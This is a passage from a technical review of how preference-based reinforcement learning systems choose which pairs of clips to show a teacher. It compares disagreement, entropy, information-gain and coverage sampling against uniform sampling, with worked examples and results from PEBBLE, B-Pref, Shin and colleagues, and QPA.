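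Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014), in *Active Reward Learning*, used numerical ratings and modelled the reward with a Gaussian process, which supplies a mean and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every outcome. Standard formulas from Bayesian optimisation nominate an outcome that is promising or uncertain. The robot asks the expert about it only if

$$\sigma / \sqrt{\beta} > \lambda,$$

where $\beta$ is the estimated variance of the noise in the expert's ratings. If that noise has a standard deviation of 20 and $\lambda$ is 1.5, the robot asks only when its own prediction has a standard deviation above 30. The rule compares what the model doesn't know with how unreliable the answer will be. In a longer version of the work, Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015), in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, raised $\lambda$ from 1.3 to 1.5 on a simulated five-joint arm.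 This roughly halved the number of queries at a moderate cost in performance.

The robot could ask only about things it had already done, because it had no model of how to produce a chosen outcome. Systems that draw queries from a replay buffer have the same limitation.

The 2015 paper also proposes a score that depends on the policy. Expected policy divergence takes a possible rating $R$ for an outcome $o$, updates the reward model and then the policy, and measures how far the result $\pi^*$ lies from the policy $\tilde\pi$ that the robot would have learned without asking:

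$$\text{EPD}(o) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim p(R \mid o, D)}\big[\text{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big].$$

On the five-joint arm, choosing queries by expected policy divergence achieved about the same reward as the best standard formula, with fewer ratings. The standard formula led to more queries even after the policy had converged, because it does not take the policy into account. But computing expected policy divergence requires at least one trial update of the reward model and the policy for every candidate. This was practical for Daniel and colleagues because their arm's policy had only about 100 parameters. They also reduced the computation by testing a single optimistic rating per candidate, one standard deviation above the mean.

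### Choosing queries with an ensemble

Christiano and colleagues cite the 2014 method as the model for their own selection rule, but they needed something cheap enough for deep networks. They dropped the policy from the calculation and measured only how much the ensemble's predictions vary. They call this "a crude approximation" and name the expected value of information as what one would ideally use. The procedure has four steps:

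1. Draw many random pairs of equal-length segments from recent experience. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many as they needed, so 140 queries would take 1,400 candidates.
2. Let every member of the ensemble predict which segment the teacher will prefer.
3. Turn each pair's predictions into a score.
4. Send the pairs with the highest scores to the teacher.

Scoring candidate pairs takes little computation because no network has to be retrained. With 50-step segments and three networks, scoring 1,400 pairs takes 420,000 reward predictions, which a GPU can make in large batches. Shin and colleagues point out that the search can also stop at any time and return the best pair found so far.

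Other robotics methods construct queries instead of picking them from a pool. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier methods that synthesise queries to maximise information gain. A synthesised query can show behaviour that the robot has never produced, but finding one requires solving a hard optimisation problem over trajectories. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, explain that the optimisation can stop at a local optimum where neither trajectory reveals much about what the person wants. They added a demonstration, or the person's latest favourite, as a third option in each query so that at least one option would be reasonable. Picking from a pool avoids this optimisation, but the query can only be as good as the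 best pair in the pool.

### The formulas

Let $p_m$ be member $m$'s predicted probability that the teacher prefers $\sigma^1$ to $\sigma^0$, and let $\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m$ be the average over the $M$ members.

**Variance.** In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues define disagreement as the variance of the predicted probabilities:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (p_m - \bar p)^2.$$

**Votes.** Shin and colleagues read the 2017 method differently. Each member votes for the segment it considers better, and if a fraction $v$ votes for $\sigma^1$, the score is

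$$v(1-v).$$

This score is the variance of the members' votes. With three members, it can only be 0 or 0.22, so many candidate pairs tie. With seven, it can take four values.

**Entropy.** The entropy of a yes-or-no prediction measures how close it is to fifty-fifty:

$$H(p) = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

The binary entropy $H(p)$ is 0 when the answer is certain and reaches its maximum of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ at $p = 0.5$. The score for a candidate pair is $H(\bar p)$, the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction $\bar p$.

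**Information gain.** This score subtracts the members' own uncertainty from the uncertainty of their average:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

The entropy $H(\bar p)$ is the total uncertainty about the answer. The subtracted term is the uncertainty that would remain if one knew which member was right, so it estimates the randomness in the teacher's answers. The difference is the epistemic part, which measures how much the answer is expected to reveal about which member is right.

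A comparison between two segments can yield at most $\ln 2$ nats of information, or one bit. Daniel and colleagues preferred ratings partly for this reason, citing a review of psychology experiments which found that people can convey 1.6 to 3.9 bits when judging a simple stimulus. However, comparisons are more consistent than ratings, which weakens that advantage.

Palan and colleagues use a fifth score, volume removal, for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. It chooses the pair that maximises

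$$\min\big\{\mathbb{E}[1 - P(\xi_1 \mid \mathbf{w})],\; \mathbb{E}[1 - P(\xi_2 \mid \mathbf{w})]\big\},$$

where $P(\xi_1 \mid \mathbf{w})$ is the probability that a person with weights $\mathbf{w}$ picks trajectory $\xi_1$. The formula rewards pairs for which either answer would rule out many weight vectors. With exact Bradley-Terry probabilities and an ensemble in place of the distribution over $\mathbf{w}$, it reduces to the smaller of $\bar p$ and $1 - \bar p$. This ranks a pool of pairs exactly as $H(\bar p)$ does, and it gives top marks to two identical clips. Palan and colleagues actually use an approximation of the probability, under which identical trajectories remove no volume.

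### Four pairs, three members

Suppose an ensemble with three members makes the following predictions for four candidate pairs. A prediction of exactly 0.5 counts as a vote against $\sigma^1$.

| Pair | Predictions | Vote score | Variance | Entropy of the mean | Mean of the entropies | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| B | 0.10, 0.50, 0.90 | 0.222 | 0.107 | 0.693 | 0.448 | 0.245 |
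| C | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.325 | 0.315 | 0.010 |
| D | 0.02, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.222 | 0.205 | 0.641 | 0.098 | 0.543 |

Entropy of the mean ranks A and B equally, and both above D. Variance and information gain both rank the pairs D, B, C, A, from highest to lowest. The vote score ties B with D and A with C.

Bayes' rule shows why A is useless to this ensemble and D is valuable. Suppose each member has a weight of one third before the teacher answers. All three members assign the same probability to each possible answer to A, so their weights don't change. For D, the weight of the member that predicted 0.02 rises to 96% if the teacher prefers $\sigma^0$ and falls to 1% if the teacher prefers $\sigma^1$, so either answer nearly settles the disagreement.

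Variance and information gain agree on these four pairs, but they can differ. When the members are close together, information gain is approximately

$$I \approx \frac{\text{Var}}{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)},$$

so the same variance counts for more when the average prediction is near 0 or 1. Predictions of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45 have the same variance as C's, but C's information gain is almost three times as large. An answer to C is less noisy, so it says more about which member is right.

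Information gain uses the same predictions as variance and needs no further network passes. Its performance may also depend less on having a large ensemble. In Shin and colleagues' one-legged hopping task, information gain produced returns of 1,089, 1,092 and 1,129 with ensembles of 3, 7 and 14, a narrower range than with disagreement. Each figure summarises only three runs, so this is weak evidence at most.

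### What each score mistakes for ignorance

The entropy of the mean prediction can be high because two clips are evenly matched, not only because the ensemble lacks knowledge. Pair A could show two equally good strides that every member values correctly and still get the highest possible score.

The vote score can exaggerate small differences between predictions. Predictions of 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 get the same score as D, 0.222, although all three members predict a near tie.

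Variance fails to distinguish a near tie from a clear preference only when the predictions are close together, but it is also sensitive to the scale of each member's rewards. Three members that predict 0.62, 0.73 and 0.95 only because their rewards differ in scale have a variance of about 0.019, eleven times that of C. The vote score does better here because it is 0 when all three votes agree.

Information gain depends on the ensemble members' estimates of how random the teacher's answers are. Networks trained on an oracle's answers tend to become overconfident, because larger rewards keep lowering their loss. An overconfident ensemble can predict 0.02, 0.98 and 0.98 for two clips that a person could hardly tell apart, and the formula then counts the teacher's randomness as something the ensemble could learn. Including a chance of random answers in the model reduces the problem. With the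 10% chance used by Christiano and colleagues, this pair's information gain drops from 0.54 to 0.40. The same change multiplies every variance by 0.81, so the ranking by variance stays the same.

All of these scores also leave out the policy. Ensemble members can disagree sharply about which of two falls is better. A person's answer would improve the reward model, but it has little value if the robot has already learned to stay upright. Both the expected value of information and the expected policy divergence would be close to zero for such a pair.

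### Which entropy?

"Entropy sampling" can refer to several different calculations. Both PEBBLE and B-Pref write the score as $H(P_\psi)$, and B-Pref describes it as the entropy of a single preference predictor. But both train three reward networks, and the formula doesn't specify how to combine their predictions.

Averaging the three networks' predictions and taking the entropy of the result gives D a score of 0.641, close to the maximum. Averaging their rewards before computing the probability ranks the four pairs in the same order. Using any one of the networks alone gives D a score of 0.098, the lowest of the four, because each network is confident about D. Averaging the three entropies also gives D 0.098 and ranks it last.

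The choice can therefore move the most informative pair from near the top of the list to the bottom. In the last two versions, the score does not measure disagreement between members and favors only pairs for which the individual networks' predictions are uncertain. Two studies that report results for entropy sampling may have tested different methods, and because the published formula is not enough to tell, anyone reproducing the comparison has to check the code.

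### Near duplicates in a batch

These methods score each pair as if it were the only query, but a feedback session sends the teacher a whole batch before the reward model retrains. If the ensemble members disagree about whether limping is better than crawling, and the buffer holds thousands of steps of both, many of the top-scoring pairs may compare a limp with a crawl.

Ranking all pairs by their initial scores can lead to redundant questions. Suppose the pool contains two copies of pair D. The first answer is worth 0.543. Once the members are reweighted using that answer, the second copy is worth 0.036 if the teacher preferred $\sigma^1$ and 0.122 if the teacher preferred $\sigma^0$, or 0.065 on average. Pair B, at 0.245, would be a much better second question if it concerns a separate dispute, but the initial ranking puts both copies of D ahead of it.

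Retraining after every answer would prevent duplicate queries in a batch, but PEBBLE would then have to retrain 1,400 times on Walker instead of ten. Calculating the joint value of a batch in advance is no easier, because 140 queries have $2^{140}$ possible combinations of answers. On a running task, Shin and colleagues got average scores of 31, 42 and 33 with 5, 10 and 20 queries per round. These scores don't isolate the effect of duplicates, because they had tuned other settings for ten queries.

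Coverage-based selection tries to make the batch varied. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues join all the states in a pair's two segments into one long vector and measure the Euclidean distance between pairs. On Quadruped, the robot observes 78 numbers at each step, so two 50-step segments make a vector of 7,800 numbers. The method then looks for a set of centres $S$, one for each query, that leaves no candidate far from its nearest centre:

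$$\min_{S}\; \max_{x \in \text{pool}}\; \min_{c \in S} \lVert x - c \rVert.$$

An exact solution is impractical, so B-Pref chooses greedily. The usual greedy method starts with one pair and repeatedly adds the candidate farthest from those already chosen. If five candidates lay on a line at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 5 and 9, and the method started at 0, it would add 9 and then 5, so only one of the three near duplicates would become a query.

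Coverage alone ignores the ensemble's predictions, so it can select unusual pairs with obvious answers. Its distance measure also only roughly matches what a person sees. Two clips of the same gait that start half a stride apart have very different joint angles at each step, so the formula places them far apart. Swapping the order of the two segments also changes the vector, although the question stays the same. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this flaw but expect it to matter little, because a random pool rarely contains the same pair in both orders.

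Hybrid selection first keeps the candidates with the highest disagreement or entropy, then uses coverage to choose a varied batch from them. For example, it could draw 1,400 random pairs, keep the 700 with the highest variance and choose 140 centres from those. Reducing the shortlist to 140 would give plain disagreement sampling, and expanding it to all 1,400 would give plain coverage. With a pool of A, B, C and two copies of D, a shortlist of three would contain B and both copies of D. Coverage would then pick B and one D, provided that B's clips look different from D's. The extra step takes time, and in B-Pref's tests the added variety did not improve on disagreement or entropy alone.

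## Measured results against uniform sampling

A fair test of query selection changes only the rule that picks the pairs, keeps the task, teacher and number of answers the same, and compares the true returns of the resulting policies. Researchers have run this test less often than the popularity of disagreement sampling would suggest, and the results are mixed. Choosing pairs by disagreement or entropy helped on a four-legged robot and some robot-arm tasks, made no visible difference on easier robots, and hurt performance on some tasks in the 2017 experiments.

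### Selection and averaging in the 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues compared their full system with versions that each lacked one part. One version kept the three predictors but picked queries at random. Another had a single predictor and also picked queries at random, because measuring disagreement requires at least two. They ran each version five times on simulated robots with 700 answers and three times on Atari games with about 5,500, all from a scripted teacher.

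An ensemble can help by choosing better queries and by averaging several predictions into a more accurate reward. The versions with random queries and with one predictor make it possible to separate these effects. Suppose they earned returns of 760 and 700, and the full system earned 800. Selection would then add 40 to the return and averaging would add 60. Someone who compared only the full system with the single predictor would see a gain of 100 and might credit all of it to the choice of queries.

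Averaging helps because some of the predictors' errors cancel. If each predictor's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of an average of $M$ predictors has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right).$$

With three predictors and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average is two thirds of $\sigma^2$, the variance of a single predictor. This improvement requires no extra answers and occurs however the system chooses its queries.

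Christiano and colleagues list the averaged ensemble among the changes that helped in early experiments, but they found that choosing queries by ensemble disagreement made performance worse on some tasks. They published the comparison with uniform sampling as learning curves, without a table of final scores, and their discussion focuses on other ablations, such as collecting all the answers at the start.

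The timing of the queries may have weakened any benefit from selecting them by disagreement. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the 700 comparisons were made at the start of training and showed the behaviour of an untrained policy. The ensemble had few or no answers to learn from then, so its disagreement mostly reflected random starting weights. Selection could therefore help with only about 525 of the queries.

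A year later, some of the same researchers switched to picking clips uniformly at random. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games, six of which had also appeared in the 2017 paper. They dropped ensemble-based selection because it had not improved on uniform sampling and had slowed the reward model's updates. They still thought selecting by uncertainty was right in principle, but they objected to the ensemble's uncertainty estimates.

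### Quadruped and the robot arms

The best evidence for query selection comes from PEBBLE. Lee and colleagues ran it with uniform, disagreement and entropy sampling on three locomotion tasks, with 1,400 answers from an oracle teacher and ten runs per sampling rule. Disagreement and entropy sampling both outperformed uniform sampling on Quadruped, but neither did on Walker or Cheetah.

Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison on six robot-arm tasks. The choice of query-selection rule made little difference on Drawer Close and Window Open, two of the simpler tasks. Disagreement and entropy generally did better than uniform sampling on Door Open, Button Press, Sweep Into and Drawer Open. They conclude that query selection matters more on complex tasks.

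The ties on easy tasks may also have occurred because the teacher gave more answers than those tasks required. PEBBLE matched training on the true reward with 1,400 answers, and if uniform sampling also reaches that level on Walker, other selection rules have little room to do better. They might still help with only 100 answers.

In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) ran PEBBLE with different numbers of answers. With 50 answers, its normalised return, averaged over training, was 0.21 on Walker and 0.35 on Cheetah. With 500, it was 0.74 and 0.86. Choosing the 50 queries better could in principle have made a large difference, but they used disagreement sampling in all their experiments, so their results include no uniform baseline.

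In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues compared six rules for choosing queries: uniform sampling, disagreement, entropy, coverage, and two hybrids combining coverage with disagreement or entropy. They ran each rule ten times on Quadruped with 1,000 answers and ten times with 2,000. Disagreement and entropy did best, even though one of the scripted teachers marked more of the pairs they selected as ties. Coverage did no better than uniform sampling and took longer to choose queries.

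The supplementary results for the six rules also cover only Quadruped. The runs on B-Pref's other three tasks all used disagreement sampling. The benchmark's evidence that selection helps therefore comes from the task where PEBBLE had already shown a gain. The two Quadruped results are not fully independent, because three of B-Pref's four authors also wrote PEBBLE and both papers tested the same algorithm.

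Metcalf and colleagues endorse disagreement sampling more strongly. They chose it because it "reliably resulted in highest performing policies" compared with B-Pref's other rules, but they report no scores for those rules. Their main comparison includes PEBBLE and three of its successors, all with disagreement sampling. Using the same rule throughout allows a fair comparison of the systems' other parts, but it doesn't test the rule itself. Disagreement sampling can become a standard choice in this way without much further testing.

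### Recorded data

Shin and colleagues published the most detailed numbers. Their agents learned from recorded data, so every selection rule drew its queries from the same fixed pool. This avoids one complication of the usual loop, where better answers change the robot's behaviour and therefore the clips available later. An oracle answered the queries, and the budgets were small, from about 15 answers on the mazes to 150 or more on the Half-Cheetah running task. Each score averages three runs.

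Choosing queries by ensemble disagreement scored higher than choosing them at random on 14 of 16 datasets when policies were trained with advantage-weighted regression, which imitates the recorded actions and favours those with better outcomes. If the two methods were equally good and the datasets independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. The median gain was 7 points, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward.

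That result is weaker than it looks, because on 11 of the 16 datasets a constant or zero reward hardly hurts the policy. The largest gain, from 104 to 176, came on expert recordings of Half-Cheetah, where a constant reward had outperformed the true reward, so a high score there is little evidence that the queries were good.

Shin and colleagues therefore concentrated on the five datasets where the reward did matter:

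| Dataset | Random | Ensemble disagreement | Ensemble information gain | Dropout disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 |
| Half-Cheetah, random recordings | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 |
| Traffic merging | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 |
| Robot kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 |

Choosing queries by ensemble disagreement scored 15 to 25 points higher than choosing them at random on four of the five datasets, and 21 points lower on traffic merging. According to the paper's discussion, disagreement won on all five, but random queries had the highest score on traffic merging. With only five datasets, a split of four to one or more uneven, in either direction, would happen 37.5% of the time if the two methods were equally good.

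The quality of the uncertainty estimates seems to matter. Across all 16 datasets, information gain from the ensemble scored higher than random selection on 10 and lower on 6. Disagreement between dropout passes scored higher than random selection on 4, lower on 11 and the same on 1. Selecting pairs with a poor measure of uncertainty can produce worse queries than selecting them at random.

The results also depend on the policy-learning algorithm. When Shin and colleagues used conservative Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and penalises actions that are rare in the data, ensemble disagreement did worse than random queries on the small maze (54.8 against 87.0), the medium maze (33.1 against 41.1) and Hopper (28.7 against 32.1). On both mazes, disagreement had done better than random queries with a different policy learner.

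Disagreement had a more consistent effect on the reward models. On all six tasks where Shin and colleagues measured accuracy, models trained on ten rounds of disagreement-based queries ranked more held-out pairs correctly than models trained on random queries. The average difference was 5 percentage points, and the largest was almost 10, on the medium maze. On traffic merging, accuracy was 88.1% with disagreement and 84.1% with random queries, yet the policy scored lower with disagreement. The extra accuracy may have been on pairs that have little effect on the policy's behavior.

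The benefit also seems to depend on how many answers the system already has. On the random recordings of Half-Cheetah, Shin and colleagues started with 25, 50 or 100 randomly chosen pairs, then selected further pairs by disagreement. This did better than random selection in each case, most clearly with 50. They suggest that 25 answers were too few to train an ensemble whose disagreement was informative, while 100 were enough to train a good reward model without selection. If so, selection is most useful in a middle range, which a researcher would have to find separately for each task.

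### Human teachers and language models

In Shin and colleagues' study with six people, each selection rule picked 15 of a person's 100 answers about the medium maze for training. Random selection averaged 119.7 and ensemble disagreement 117.8, while a policy trained on the true reward scored 134.6. Random selection did better for four participants, worse for one, and almost the same for the sixth. With so few people, a 2-point difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign of the 15-point gain from disagreement seen on the same maze with a scripted teacher.

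Shin and colleagues attribute this to the small pool of 100 answers, which leaves a selection rule little to choose from. When they combined all 600 answers into one pool, the scores were almost identical, at 122.5 for random selection and 122.6 for disagreement. Their explanation is plausible, but choosing 15 queries from a pool of 100 gives about seven candidates per query, not many fewer than the ten Christiano and colleagues used. If selection needs a much larger pool to work, the usual procedure may not provide one.

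Random selection has also been hard to beat for language models, as Gleave and Irving found with summaries. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, training each directly on comparisons of its own answers without a separate reward model. The selection rule, which used no ensemble, chose the prompts on which the model's answers were most uncertain, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in implied reward. Compared with random selection, the rule did not consistently improve the trained model's win rate against the original model, and each cycle of queries and training took about 20 times as long. It seemed to make training more stable for one model, Gemma-2B. With one judge, random selection reduced that model's accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9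 because some runs collapsed, while the rule left accuracy almost unchanged. Oh and colleagues think random pairs do well because a pre-trained model already produces informative answers. That reasoning applies less to a robot that starts with no skills, so the result is only indirect evidence about robot learning.

### What a few runs can detect

Two runs of the same system can end very differently because of their random seeds. In Metcalf and colleagues' ten runs of PEBBLE on Quadruped with 500 answers, the normalised return averaged 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.21. If two selection rules both have this standard deviation $s$ and get $n$ runs each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between their averages extends

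$$\pm\, t_{2n-2}\; s\sqrt{2/n}$$

either side of the measured value, where $t_{2n-2}$ is a multiplier from the t distribution that grows as the number of runs falls. With ten runs per rule, the margin is 0.20. With five it is 0.31, and with three it is 0.48.

These margins are large compared with the effects in question. When Metcalf and colleagues gave PEBBLE 500 answers instead of 50 on Quadruped, its normalised return rose by 0.18, from 0.38 to 0.56. A comparison with ten runs per rule could easily miss an equally large gain from a better selection rule. Detecting an improvement of 0.10 four times out of five would take about 70 runs of each rule.

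The ties on Walker and Cheetah are therefore weak evidence that selection has no effect there, unless the runs on those tasks varied much less. The harm that Christiano and colleagues saw on some tasks is uncertain for the same reason. They tested many robots and games with three or five runs each, and a selection rule with no effect would look harmful on some of them by chance. The gain on Quadruped is the most convincing positive result because it appeared with 1,000, 1,400 and 2,000 answers, but it comes from one robot and one algorithm.

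Tuning may also have favoured disagreement sampling. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues tuned each algorithm separately for each task, and their main runs used disagreement sampling. If they also used it while tuning, the learning rates and session sizes suit it better than they suit uniform sampling. A stricter comparison would tune each sampling rule separately with the same amount of computation.

Nearly all the teachers were programs, and most were oracles, which always answer correctly. Selection rules tend to pick pairs that are hard to judge, and a person would make more mistakes on those than on randomly chosen pairs. The published gains may therefore overstate what the same rules would achieve with human answers, and the test with six participants is too small to show whether they do.

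### How many answers selection saves

To measure how many answers a system saves by choosing its queries well, a researcher would run uniform sampling with different numbers of answers and find how many it needs to match the performance of selection. If selection with 1,000 answers did as well as uniform sampling with 1,500, it would save a third. The comparisons on Quadruped gave every rule the same number of answers, so they show a gain in performance but not how many answers selection would save.

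On a hard task, a small gain in return could match the effect of collecting many more answers. On Quadruped, a tenfold increase in answers raised PEBBLE's normalised return by 0.18. If return grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of answers, a gain of 0.05 would match the effect of multiplying the answers by $10^{0.05/0.18} \approx 1.9$. This estimate is rough because it relies on two budgets and noisy averages.

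Shin and colleagues' accuracy figures allow a more direct estimate for reward models. On Half-Cheetah, the model trained on random queries ranked 87.3% of held-out pairs correctly after 150 answers. With disagreement, accuracy was 85.2% after 100 answers and 94.2% after 150. A straight line between those two points crosses 87.3% at about 112 answers, a saving of 38. The same calculation for the two mazes gives smaller numbers of answers but similar proportions:

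| Task | Answers with random queries | Accuracy reached | Answers needed with disagreement | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 15 | 86.7% | about 12.5 | 17% |
| Medium maze | 15 | 68.6% | about 11 | 24% |
| Half-Cheetah | 150 | 87.3% | about 112 | 26% |

Where selection helps, a reasonable guess is that it saves between a sixth and a quarter of the answers. At four seconds per answer, saving a quarter would spare a person about 23 minutes on a locomotion task where PEBBLE uses 1,400 answers, and almost 14 hours on an arm task with 50,000. But this estimate comes from three tasks with a perfect teacher and is based on the accuracy of the reward model. Higher accuracy does not guarantee a better policy, as the traffic task shows.

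Other changes to the system have saved more human effort. Ibarz and colleagues found that adding expert demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach the same performance on Atari. Metcalf and colleagues trained the reward network to predict the robot's next state as well as the teacher's preferences, which let it learn from all the robot's experience, not only the clips the teacher had compared. On Quadruped, one version of this method reached a normalised return of 0.65 with 50 answers, while PEBBLE reached 0.56 with 500. Both systems chose their queries by disagreement, so the difference came from the additional training.

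## Queries about behaviour the current policy no longer produces

A replay buffer mixes new experience with old, so a query can show the teacher behaviour that the robot no longer produces. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this is why disagreement sampling often does little better than uniform sampling. In this problem, which they call query-policy misalignment, the teacher's answers improve the reward model in situations that the current policy never reaches, so they contribute little to policy learning.

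PEBBLE's experiments drew candidate queries from the 100 most recent trajectories. If the current policy resembles only the last ten, a random pair of segments has a 1% chance of coming entirely from those ten and a 19% chance of including at least one segment from them. Disagreement sampling doesn't correct this and may make it worse. The ensemble may disagree most about rare events, such as contortions left over from pre-training, which matter little once the robot can walk. But the members may also disagree about newly learned behaviour, since it lacks answers too. Finding out which pairs the rule picks in practice takes an experiment.

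### The navigation test

Hu and colleagues started with a toy task. A point begins at (1, 1) on a plane and has to reach (10, 10), moving by at most 1 along each axis per step. The true reward is minus the distance to the goal. PEBBLE received one answer about five-step segments in each of eight feedback sessions. The first pair was random in every run. After that, one version used uniform sampling, another used disagreement sampling, and a third took segments only from the agent's most recent experience.

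Uniform and disagreement sampling mostly chose pairs outside the area the current policy was visiting. The version with recent segments learned the task much better. Its learned reward did not match the true one, but it penalised detours more strictly, which helped the agent find the direct route. This illustrates the problem clearly, though the plots of where the queries fell cover only the second to fifth pairs.

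Hu and colleagues then checked three larger tasks: Walker-walk, Walker-run and Cheetah-run. At each session they calculated how likely the current policy was to take the actions in the queried segments. The likelihood was low for PEBBLE's usual queries and much higher for recent ones. This confirms the mismatch, but a low likelihood alone doesn't prove that an answer was wasted.

### The error bound

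A short derivation explains why errors on unvisited behaviour might not matter. Let $d^\pi$ be the distribution of states and actions that policy $\pi$ visits, and let $\lVert f \rVert_{d^\pi}$ be the average size of $f$ over those visits. The agent keeps an estimate $\hat Q$ of the return that follows each state and action under the learned reward $\hat r$. Suppose the reward model's average error on visited behaviour is at most $\epsilon$, and the estimate $\hat Q$ is off by at most $\alpha$ on average from the value it is meant to approximate:

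$$\lVert \hat r - r \rVert_{d^\pi} \le \epsilon, \qquad \lVert Q^\pi_{\hat r} - \hat Q \rVert_{d^\pi} \le \alpha.$$

The error relative to the true value $Q^\pi_r$ is then at most

$$\lVert Q^\pi_r - \hat Q \rVert_{d^\pi} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha.$$

The first term comes from adding up the reward errors of successive steps, $\epsilon + \gamma\epsilon + \gamma^2\epsilon + \dots$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an average reward error of 0.01 adds at most 1 to the error in the estimated return. The formula doesn't include behaviour outside $d^\pi$, so a reward model could be badly wrong about crawling without affecting the bound for a robot that always walks.

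However, the bound covers only how accurately the agent evaluates its current policy. To improve the policy, the agent has to compare its usual actions with alternatives it rarely takes, and the bound doesn't limit the errors there. Hu and colleagues offer it as an intuition for their method and don't claim it guarantees a better policy.

### Asking only about recent behaviour

The most exact remedy would be to run the current policy before each feedback session and ask only about the resulting behaviour, but this takes extra robot time. Hu and colleagues' method, QPA, instead draws random pairs from the most recent trajectories, using 10 on most tasks and 30 or 60 on the robot-arm tasks. This mainly means shrinking the buffer that supplies the queries in the code they started from. Random selection needs no ensemble, so QPA trains a single reward model.

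QPA also changes policy training by using what Hu and colleagues call hybrid experience replay, which takes half of each batch from the recent trajectories and half from the whole replay buffer. With batches of 1,024 steps and a buffer of 500 episodes, uniform replay would include about 20 steps from the last ten episodes, while hybrid replay includes more than 500. The agent's value estimates therefore improve fastest where the teacher has just given answers. After the last query, QPA returns to uniform replay.

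Finally, QPA augments the data by cutting 20 pairs of shorter segments, each 35 to 45 steps long, from every pair of 50-step segments and giving them all the original pair's answer. A budget of 100 answers becomes 2,000 training pairs, although they contain far less information than 2,000 separate answers would.

Hu and colleagues tested QPA on six locomotion and three manipulation tasks with an oracle teacher and five runs per method. They compared it with PEBBLE and with SURF, a version of PEBBLE that also trains the reward model on some of its own confident predictions. Both baselines used disagreement sampling. The table gives average returns for the locomotion tasks and success rates for the manipulation tasks.

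| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker-run | 100 | 234 | 400 | 468 | 832 |
| Cheetah-run | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped-walk | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Quadruped-run | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid-stand | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Door Unlock | 2,000 | 74% | 51% | 80% | 100% |
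| Drawer Open | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |
| Door Open | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

QPA did best on all nine tasks. If it were only as good as PEBBLE and the tasks were independent, one of the two would win every task about 0.4% of the time. The gaps on individual tasks are less certain. On Quadruped-walk, for example, both methods had a standard deviation of about 300, well above the difference of 179. With five runs each, only the two Walker tasks show a gap over PEBBLE that is too large to attribute to chance.

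QPA appears to save a larger share of answers than the sixth to a quarter estimated earlier for disagreement sampling. On Walker-walk, QPA scored 672 with 60 answers, while PEBBLE scored 571 with 150. On Quadruped-run, QPA scored 404 with 600 answers, about the same as PEBBLE's 410 with 1,000. QPA also learned faster than PEBBLE on Cheetah-run from 100 answers supplied by two people. But all of these figures compare complete systems, so the savings may not come from query selection alone.

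### How much comes from the choice of queries

Hu and colleagues added the components to PEBBLE one at a time to separate their effects. Recent queries alone improved the results, with clear gains on Walker-walk, Walker-run and Cheetah-run. The full gain also required hybrid replay, which helped slightly on some tasks even without recent queries. Data augmentation helped in most but not all cases.

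Even the version with only recent queries may differ from PEBBLE in both pool size and selection rule. PEBBLE ranks pairs from a large pool by disagreement, while QPA picks pairs at random from a small one. Hu and colleagues describe the change both as random selection and as a smaller buffer, so it is unclear whether the modified PEBBLE kept its disagreement ranking.

QPA normally takes all its queries from recent trajectories. A cleaner test took 20% or 50% of them from the whole replay buffer instead and left the rest of the method unchanged, including random selection, replay and augmentation. Performance on the locomotion tasks fell, so recency itself seems to have helped. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that a search through the whole buffer finds high-reward behaviour only by luck. Enlarging the recent pool to 50 trajectories removed its advantage on Quadruped-run. Shrinking it to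 five did not always help, possibly because segments from so few trajectories are too similar.

The rule that performed best in these comparisons samples uniformly from a smaller pool. This makes it a better baseline for disagreement sampling than uniform sampling from the whole buffer, which most published tests use. A system that ranks pairs from the whole buffer by disagreement may outperform one that picks random pairs from the same buffer, yet still do worse than one that picks random pairs from the last ten episodes without computing disagreement.

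Misalignment also can't fully explain the weak results. Hu and colleagues note that on-policy methods don't have this problem, because their queries are naturally about the current policy's behaviour. But Christiano and colleagues' 2017 system was on-policy and drew its candidate queries from recent experience, and disagreement sampling still hurt its performance on some tasks.

### Disagreement within a relevant pool

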